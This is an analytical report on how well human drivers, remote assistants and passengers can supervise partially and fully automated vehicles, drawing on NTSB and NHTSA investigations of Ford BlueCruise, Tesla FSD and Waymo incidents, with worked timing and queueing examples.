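### BlueCruise and where the drivers were looking

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, which gives investigators better evidence of where the driver was looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024, which killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered to avoid it.

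In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford was travelling at 75 mph towards a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds. Allowing for the time needed to brake hard, the driver had more than 9 seconds to respond.

The driver was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The camera system had warned him to watch the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief glances at the road in between. NTSB gives the total time he spent glancing at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about 1 second in another.

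During those 5 seconds, Ford's system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for 5 seconds, and a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road reset the timer. He could therefore spend nearly all his time looking at the screen without getting another warning.

The NTSB cites research that may explain why such short glances don't help much. In one laboratory experiment, people shown brief road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

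Even if the driver had been watching the road, he wouldn't have known at the start of the 12 seconds that the Honda had stopped. NTSB considers looming the main cue that it was stationary. For a car about 1.8 m wide, looming reaches the theory section's threshold of 0.05 radians per second about 35 m away, which at the Ford's speed was only a second before impact. Weaker signs come earlier, and the Honda probably had at least some of its lights on. Another driver, who reached the Honda a few seconds before the Ford, changed lanes in time.

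In Philadelphia, the Ford was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a car that had stopped behind another. The driver could see about 160 m ahead. At 72 mph, she had 2.7 seconds before she needed to start braking hard. At the speed limit, she would have had 6.5 seconds, more than twice as long. She was able to use BlueCruise at that speed.

The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol or other substances and had probably been using her phone. NTSB found that Ford's camera system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, so a driver could hold up a phone and read it without getting a warning. Because the Philadelphia driver was impaired, this crash is weaker evidence about how a sober person supervises a car.

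A Ford spokesperson said that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system. Shepardson reported that Ford would seriously consider NTSB's recommendations and that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded what the car detected saved nothing, possibly because it lost power in the impact. Ford learned about the crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. No federal rule requires cars to record this information, but the NTSB wants one.

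### Full Self-Driving and manoeuvres that surprise the driver

In the BlueCruise crashes and the frontal Autopilot crashes, the car generally kept going when it should have stopped. NHTSA's October 2025 inquiry into Full Self-Driving, PE25012, is mainly about cars that do something unexpected. The agency is examining whether some of these actions "forestall the driver's supervision" (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025), meaning that a driver could be watching carefully and still have no chance to prevent the mistake.

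NHTSA began with 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other cars crossed double yellow lines or turned into the wrong side of the road, and some appear to have moved into an oncoming lane with little warning to the driver.

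Drivers can have very different amounts of time to respond to these mistakes. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, 5 m from crossing traffic, and sets off at 1.5 m/s². The driver has about 2.3 seconds after the car starts moving to brake hard and stop short of the traffic. That is usually enough for someone who is watching the light, especially with a foot near the brake.

Now suppose the car is moving and starts to swerve into an oncoming lane. It is 0.8 m from the centre line and accelerates sideways at 1 m/s². If the driver can steer back with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², they have about 1 second to start doing so and stay out of the lane. But, as with the slower drift in the theory section, the movement may not look unusual until the car has gone 0.3 m, when the driver has only about a quarter of a second left. If another car is coming, even an ideal supervisor would probably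 respond too late.

If the indicator came on 2 seconds before the car moved, the driver would have about 3 seconds in total to respond. They would still have to realise that the car was about to enter an oncoming lane rather than an ordinary one.

NHTSA then asked Tesla how much time drivers had in each case. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, listed 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports, some of which may describe the same incidents. For every confirmed or alleged crash, Tesla had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation.

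The timelines should include what the software detected, planned and displayed to the driver, and when the driver steered or braked. They should also show when the car switched on its turn signals and whether it classified the driver as attentive. With these records, investigators could measure the time between the first sign that the car was about to make a mistake and the last chance to prevent it, which they can rarely do from crash reports alone.

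Tesla's answers could depend heavily on what it assumes about an attentive driver. Somebody who expects the car to run the red light can brake as soon as it moves, but a real supervisor first has to notice that it isn't just creeping forward. Tesla also has an interest in finding that an attentive driver could have intervened, because that would support its position that FSD is a Level 2 system whose driver must be ready to act at all times. NHTSA asked for the underlying logs and video as well as Tesla's opinion, so it can check the company's conclusions. NHTSA set a deadline of 19 January 2026.

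### Fog, glare and warnings just before the crash

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE24031, into FSD in poor visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that glare or something in the air was impairing the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

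Tesla itself estimated that its update to its visibility software might have affected three of these crashes. The company has also said publicly that a method it calls "direct photon counting" stops glare from degrading the cameras' performance. NHTSA said in March that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the document that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) raised concerns about both the original and updated versions of the warning system. The count of nine may also be too low because of limits in how Tesla labels its data.

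Drivers can often notice fog or low sun, but these conditions also make the road harder to see. If fog limits visibility to 60 m, a car travelling at 29 m/s needs all 60 m to stop under hard braking, which leaves the driver no time to respond to an obstacle. At 20 m/s, the driver would have about 1.6 seconds. A car that slows down when it enters fog may therefore help its driver more than one that sounds an alert when it loses track of the vehicle ahead.

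Both FSD inquiries were still active in July 2026, when the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) described the visibility inquiry as a possible step towards a recall of 3.2 million cars.

### When the intervention is the mistake

The Associated Press reported on a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas. A Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system.

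The car's data shifts the fatal mistake from the software to the driver. Without it, the crash would have looked like a software failure that the driver couldn't stop, because he had said the software was driving. If he pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake, he may have been trying to avoid a crash and instead made the situation far worse. If he meant to speed up, he made an ordinary driving error while the automation was still nominally on. In either case, a person with control of the pedals can cause a crash as well as prevent one.

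The Autopilot inquiry offers better evidence than one unusual crash that drivers can put themselves in danger when they override the automation. In 111 of the 467 crashes that NHTSA sorted into types, the driver appears to have inadvertently turned off the automatic steering but not the cruise control, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. That could be enough time to steer back, but only if the driver realised what had happened. A driver who has nudged the wheel and felt the car resist may assume the car is still steering.

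Faster reactions won't prevent this kind of crash if the driver doesn't know the automatic steering has switched off. A clear sound when it switches off would help. So would a design that NHTSA found in other makers' cars, which suspends the automatic steering while the driver turns the wheel and then resumes it. This makes small corrections less risky and may make drivers more willing to correct the car early.

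### Remedies for inattention and for surprise

In San Antonio and in more than half of the Autopilot crashes with visibility data, the hazard was in view for at least 5 seconds. In Tempe, the operator had somewhat less time but still enough. Getting people to look at the road would probably have prevented some of these crashes. Driver monitoring has to add up glances over a longer period to do this. Employers of safety operators can also review recordings and put a second person in the car, as Uber eventually did.

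Monitoring drivers isn't enough, because people can look at a hazard and still wait for the car to respond. Automatic emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything. However, the NTSB thinks both BlueCruise crashes were probably beyond what Ford's system could handle at the time, since the cars were approaching stationary vehicles at motorway speed in the dark. A newer federal standard covers such situations, but until cars can meet it, limiting speed gives both the driver and the emergency braking more time to respond. Carmakers could stop partial automation from exceeding the speed limit, particularly in work zones.

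When a car suddenly swerves into an oncoming lane, even a driver watching the road with both hands on the wheel may have only a fraction of a second to respond. Paying closer attention would barely help, because people can't react that fast. Under Bainbridge's principle, a process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic safeguard, or nobody should run it.

Such a safeguard could be a separate check that blocks any planned path across a double yellow line unless the car has a clear reason to cross it, such as an obstruction. The car could also indicate early, show its planned path and then wait a couple of seconds before moving sideways, which would slightly delay a few lane changes. Where the software can't reliably tell which lanes carry oncoming traffic, the safest option is to make FSD unavailable.

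When a self-driving car sets off at a red light, an attentive driver can often stop it, but it would be easy to give the driver more time. For example, the car could sound a chime and wait a second before leaving a traffic light. Drivers might come to ignore the chime after thousands of correct starts, so it would be a poor substitute for a car that reads the signal correctly.

### Why crash files can't show how often people fail

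Investigators usually hear about a driver's intervention only if it failed. When a driver notices a stopped car and steers around it, there is normally no police report or inquiry. Drivers who braked early also mostly avoided crashing, so they never entered the data. The finding that 82% of drivers braked late or not at all therefore applies to drivers who crashed, not to all Autopilot users who face the same hazard.

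This selection can also mislead readers about which hazards are hardest to catch. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds and only 8 in which it was visible for less than 2. If Autopilot had failed to respond to 10,000 of the long-visible hazards and 100 of the sudden ones (both totals are invented), about 0.6% of the long-visible hazards and 8% of the sudden ones would have ended in a crash. Long-visible hazards would account for most of the crashes because drivers met so many more of them, even though each sudden hazard was about 14 times as likely to end in one.

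The real totals are unknown, so the true pattern could be quite different. Researchers would need to record every time the car failed to respond to a hazard, including when the driver intervened or nothing happened. The MIT study of Autopilot had nearly the opposite problem, because it included no crashes. Neither the crash investigations nor the MIT study can show what share of mistakes drivers catch, and combining them doesn't help, because they cover different drivers, roads and software versions.

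By chance, the crash files include some cases where a driver avoided a crash. NTSB knows about the driver who swerved around the Honda in San Antonio only because the Ford hit the Honda moments later. In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford also swerved around the stopped cars in time, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

The complaints about FSD are more useful in this respect, since most of the original 58 incidents didn't end in a crash. The driver may have prevented a crash in some, and there may have been no traffic coming in others. But complaints also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, and probably many that drivers noticed but never reported.

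Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether a driver could have responded in time. Investigators know where the hazard was and can measure exactly when it came into view, but the driver had to pick it out from everything else on the road with no particular reason to expect it. A finding that an attentive driver had enough time is therefore good evidence that avoiding the crash was physically possible, but much weaker evidence that most people would have managed it.

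## Records of remote assistance and remote driving

In the crashes described so far, someone was in the driver's seat. When a driverless car needs help, the person who gives it may be in another state or on another continent, and sees only what the car transmits. The most detailed public accounts of this work are letters that seven companies, including the driverless-lorry operator Aurora (2026), sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Federal investigators, crash reports and a hearing in San Francisco have added cases in which the help was wrong or late.

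### How a driverless car asks for help

In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and the worker only advises it. Waymo's letter and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describe the procedure at that company:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. It slows or stops if necessary.
2. It sends a question, which goes to a free worker who has passed a test for that type of request.
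3. The worker looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected. They can rewind the pictures to see what happened earlier.
4. The worker answers the question, picks a lane or suggests a path.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path.
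6. The worker returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo says that its remote workers answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before they reply. If advice doesn't get a stopped car moving, Waymo may send someone to drive it away. Other companies work similarly. Motional's cars, for example, typically stop and propose a plan, which a remote worker can approve or replace.

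Waymo's workers don't watch any car continuously, so they can't catch a silent failure.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by whether the worker carries out the manoeuvre, rather than by whether the worker's desk has a steering wheel. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that in remote driving, the worker receives a notification from the car, assesses the scene, sends a series of driving commands to bring the car past the difficulty, and then asks it to drive itself again.

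Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that reported using remote driving in service, and it calls this a last resort. Its workers can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### The wrong answer in Austin

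NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car sent the right question but received a wrong answer.

At about 7:55 on a clear morning in Austin, Texas, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms (folding signs on the driver's side). The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

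An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

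The car had already stopped, and waiting another ten seconds would have put nobody in danger, so time wasn't the problem. The car had behaved correctly until a person gave it bad advice, whereas a human backup is usually expected to correct the car's mistakes.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It expected its inquiry into Waymo and Austin's school buses to take 12 to 14 months (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so its findings should come in early 2027. NHTSA is separately examining whether a December 2025 recall fixed the wider problem (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

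### What the worker may have seen

Waymo's tools would normally have shown the worker live pictures of the bus. But the NTSB hasn't published what was on the screen or how long the worker looked at it, so the explanations below are only possibilities.

The bus was on the far side of the road, and the three cars that passed it drove between it and the Waymo, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so someone who looked only briefly could miss them. The worker may also have seen other drivers going past the bus and inferred that it wasn't picking anyone up.

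The question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. A worker who thought the vehicle wasn't a school bus would answer "No", and so would one who recognised a school bus but thought its signals were off. Separate questions might have made the worker look for the signals specifically. The worker could also have seen everything correctly but pressed the wrong button.

Waymo assesses workers on both speed and accuracy. Assessing speed could encourage hasty answers, although the company also withdraws a worker's certification immediately after a mistake. Nothing published so far shows that haste played a part in Austin.

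Markey's office has asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its workers to hold a licence. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so pictures a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. A frozen or badly blurred picture could explain the mistake.

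### Why the car followed the advice

All seven companies say that their cars won't act on unsafe advice. This safeguard works best when the car has information that the worker lacks, such as that a cyclist has just appeared. In Austin, the car requested help because its system was uncertain about the signals, so it had no firm basis for overruling the worker. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

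Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the car thinks there is an 80% chance that the signals are active, and workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%

The worker is probably right, but the car shouldn't go on that basis alone, because a mistake could kill a child, while waiting needlessly would delay it by a few seconds. If wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the car should wait unless the chance that the worker is wrong is below about 1%. It could stay where it is or send the question to a second worker, though a second opinion would help less if both workers had the same obstructed view.

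Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs a worker's answer, so it isn't clear whether the software accounted for its own uncertainty.

This mistake became known because Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. If a worker gives a wrong answer elsewhere and nobody crashes, the only record may be in the company's logs.

### How remote workers build a picture of the scene

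Bainbridge's plant operators could arrive early to get a feel for the process, but a remote assistant joins a scene they have never seen and may answer within seconds. The assistant also can't feel the car move and may not hear what is happening around it.

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how well people cope when several cars need help. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Depending on the trial, they drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the car to follow, or chose from paths the car suggested.

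Average workload, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. People also missed more requests and left cars waiting longer. Choosing a suggested path was the easiest method and left cars waiting for the least time. Its workload was 6.1, compared with 9.7 for drawing a path.

The participants were novices and the simulation had no communication delay, so the exact figures may not apply to trained staff, but the advantage of choosing over drawing is probably more general. The Austin worker had an even simpler task, answering a yes-or-no question, but still got it wrong. Making a question easy to answer doesn't ensure that people look carefully first, and may even discourage it.

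In an earlier experiment that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated lorries and helped with five incidents. The participants wanted a view all the way round the vehicle. They were also unsure when the lorry could take over again, which matters most for a remote driver, who has to know when it is safe to hand back control.

Remote staff can also receive information through touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people watched for hazards around simulated cars and drones while wearing a vest that could show where a hazard was by vibrating on the matching part of the body. This might help someone who is already monitoring a vehicle, but most remote assistants connect only after the car sends a request for help.

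### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to give a rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most of them on their own, and that the figures would help competitors. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, which doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

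Other published figures barely narrow down the rate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has 3,000 cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week, and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time. That is one worker for every 43 cars, and at most about 11 seconds of staff time per mile. If each request took 10 seconds of a worker's time, the cars could be getting an answer as often as once a mile. The true rate is probably far lower, since these workers also handle collisions and check whether cabins are clean.

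The rate matters because even very accurate workers would make mistakes at this scale. Suppose a car needs an answer every 50 miles and workers are wrong once in 1,000 answers (both numbers are invented). Waymo's fleet would receive about 80 wrong answers a week. Most might be harmless, but without the real figures nobody outside the company can tell whether the Austin incident was unusual.

Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its remote assistance in 2025. The audit covered training and procedures and confirmed that the workers weren't driving the cars. Waymo's letter gives no error rate.

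The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said in a statement on 31 March that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing legislation.

### How far a car travels during the delay

Most of the companies disclosed how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the worker. The distance the car covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
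|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 0.4 to 0.6 m | 3 to 4 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 0.7 m | 4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m | 6 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 1.1 m | 7 m |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 ms | 1.3 m | 9 m |

These are typical delays, and the worst are longer. May Mobility's delay can reach 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 15 m. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla is the company whose staff sometimes steer cars remotely.

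A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car. If each delay is 150 milliseconds and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car at 10 mph would travel 8 m before it began to brake, with only 1.3 m of that due to the connection. At 65 mph, the car would travel 52 m, again mostly because of the driver's response time.

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. This is partly because delay matters less in remote assistance. If a worker takes five seconds to study a stationary bus, another half second of transmission delay makes little difference. Longer delays could still mislead someone advising a moving car.

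Colley and colleagues also cite Cummings and others, who warned that it would be unsafe to expect a remote worker to take over at high speed within seconds. Cummings and others considered remote control more plausible below 10 mph or after the car has pulled over, which is close to the limits Tesla has set.

### Tesla's collisions under remote driving

Low speed hasn't prevented collisions. *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a UA.News article based on an analysis by the website Electrek, lists five collisions that Tesla reported to NHTSA.

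| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | Not given |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

In the first case, the car wouldn't move and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was also behind the wheel in January. Both monitors had a direct view and a brake pedal but didn't prevent the collisions, perhaps because they assumed that the remote driver had things under control.

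Communication delay is unlikely to explain the two slowest collisions. At 0.4 mph, a car moves about 5 cm during a 0.3-second delay. The Dallas car was trying to squeeze between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and the remote driver probably misjudged the gap. Better views of the car's corners might help more than a faster connection. At 9 mph, a car travels 1.2 m during the same delay, about the distance it needs to stop under hard braking, so the delay could have contributed to the collision at that speed.

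Five of the 36 robotaxi incident reports Tesla had filed involved remote drivers. They take over only when the car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so the five reports aren't evidence that remote drivers are worse than the software. There is also no way to show that remote drivers are safe, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often they drive.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a worker a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests that a backlog developed, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

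In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the peak of the power cut. One car could stop several times, so this is not a count of stranded cars, though news reports have often described it as one. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Emergency crews couldn't always reach Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

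A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 70 workers take 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. At 200 requests a minute they just about keep up. At 300, the backlog grows by 90 a minute, and after 20 minutes there are 1,800 requests waiting. A car that asks then will wait almost nine minutes for an answer that takes 20 seconds to give. (Only the number of workers is real.)

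Some stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to an analysis on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard to do if they handle each request separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

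Waymo has since improved its staffing for major incidents. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can also alert its whole fleet to a power cut, so that cars cross dark signals without requesting remote help. The fleet-wide alert is probably the more effective change, because a company can't keep enough staff on duty for the rare hour when hundreds of cars need the same help. But it removes a human check and works only for problems that Waymo has anticipated.

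### Rules for remote staff

No U.S. federal standards govern remote assistance, according to Markey's report. Since July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has required operators of driverless cars to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state's motor vehicle department also sets training requirements for remote staff, and Zoox says it meets them. Nuro says the department reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits.

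The 30-second rule addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but a deputy fire chief told the San Francisco hearing that remote staff are sometimes unable to move a stalled car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got in and drove the car away.

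German law gives the remote worker a more formal role. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or switch off the automated driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, and the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025. A duty to approve manoeuvres makes it clear who is responsible, but a supervisor could still make the same mistake as the Austin worker.

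### Hazards that leave no time to ask

The companies mainly respond to concerns about delay by saying that remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions. Waymo says that its cars brake and swerve without waiting for advice. Aurora says that a lorry that gets no answer to a request will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows this division of labour. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a primary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and hurried across from in front of it. The SUV ahead of that car hid her from view. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and directed the Waymo to the kerb only after the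 collision.

No remote worker could have helped sooner. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that, according to Waymo, the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would take about 0.7 seconds to slow that much. Even a worker already watching the car's cameras would have needed about 1.05 seconds to get a command to the car: 0.15 for the picture to arrive, 0.75 for a very fast response and 0.15 for the command to travel back.

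Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This fairly compares reactions at the same speed, but a cautious driver might have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. The Waymo had left a 15 mph zone about 12 m earlier. If it had still been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same distance, it would have stopped just short of her. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including their speed.

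Waymo says in its letter that its cars have driven 127 million driverless miles with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have in the same areas. Since remote staff can't respond to sudden hazards, the cars must be mainly responsible for avoiding them. The figure is therefore good evidence for the companies' claim that cars can handle urgent hazards alone.

Waymo calculated this comparison itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how often people crash on similar roads. That estimate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so an attentive, sober driver would compare better. The figure also covers the whole service, including any crashes that remote workers helped to prevent or cause, so it doesn't measure how reliable their advice is. It counts only serious crashes, which leaves out the school bus in Austin and the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in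 San Francisco.

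## Accounts from passengers in driverless cars

Passengers in a driverless taxi can see a mistake as it happens, while remote staff usually connect only after the car sends a request for help. But passengers can't steer or brake. Much of the evidence on how passengers cope comes from a few frightening rides that people described to reporters or posted about online.

### What a passenger can see and do

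A screen in the cabin of a Waymo shows what the car has detected. One rider quoted by Waymo was impressed that the car had detected a whole group of cyclists. In principle, a passenger could also notice that something was missing from the screen, as a supervising driver might.

Screens can be much less informative when something goes wrong. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. One user's car met another robotaxi at a turn, and neither moved for 10 to 20 minutes. The screen showed only that there was a car ahead. Another user saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard and didn't know what they meant.

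Waymo lets passengers operate the seats and windows but not the steering wheel or pedals. The table shows what else they can do, based mainly on Waymo's *In-car features* and its other instructions.

| Action | What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tap "Pull over" | The car looks for a safe place and stops | At least 3 seconds from 30 mph or 8 seconds from 70 mph, plus the time to find a place |
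| Tap "Support" | A support worker talks to the passenger | Waymo gives no figure |
| Change the destination in the app | The car takes a new route | Waymo gives no figure |
| Call 911 | The passenger reaches emergency services, and a call through the app also alerts Support | Depends on how far away help is |
| Wait for roadside assistance, if the car can't continue | A Waymo employee drives the car | "Within a few minutes", according to Waymo |

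Waymo doesn't say how quickly its cars pull over. The stopping times in the table assume braking at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets for a driverless car bringing itself to a safe stop.

Passengers also need time to find the "Pull over" button. In the version of Waymo's instructions used for the table, it is under the cabin preferences, along with temperature and legroom, but in another version it is directly on the passenger screen. Passengers with a phone within reach can also use the button in the app.

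Even an expert can struggle to find the right control. On one of the Chinese rides, Deng panicked when she noticed the car driving abnormally slowly, and wanted to get out. She couldn't see an emergency button, but eventually found a phone icon on the screen and explained the problem to customer service. A remote driver then stopped the car. Deng and He later found an SOS button above the front passenger seat in Pony.ai's cars, but found nothing in the car that explained it.

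They also found contradictory instructions for opening the doors. The instructions in a safety video were to press an emergency release button, while those on a door sign were to pull the handle twice. The EU regulation requires a way out once the car has stopped, but not that the doors open while it is moving.

Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA is auditing how Tesla decided that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

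The Cybercab's lack of controls may matter less to passengers than one would expect, because Waymo's passengers aren't allowed to drive either. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that a Waymo ride stops if anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the controls. The lack of controls may matter more to people outside the car. In Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo and drove it out of an ambulance's way, which wouldn't have been possible with a Cybercab.

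### Twenty seconds in a construction zone

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco. About five minutes into the journey along Highway 101, they reached a construction zone, according to *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026). The car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and accelerated.

Slade estimated that the car sped through the zone for about 20 seconds and reached 70 mph. He saw signs, lights and what looked like trucks. A highway patrol car chased them, and the officers shouted "Stop Waymo". In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade recalled telling his fiancée they were going to die.

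He also said "no one was picking up", which suggests they tried to call support. They couldn't open the doors or get into the driver's seat. None of the published accounts mentions whether they tapped "Pull over". The car eventually left the freeway by itself and stopped in a residential neighbourhood. A support worker then asked what they wanted to do, and they said they wanted to get out.

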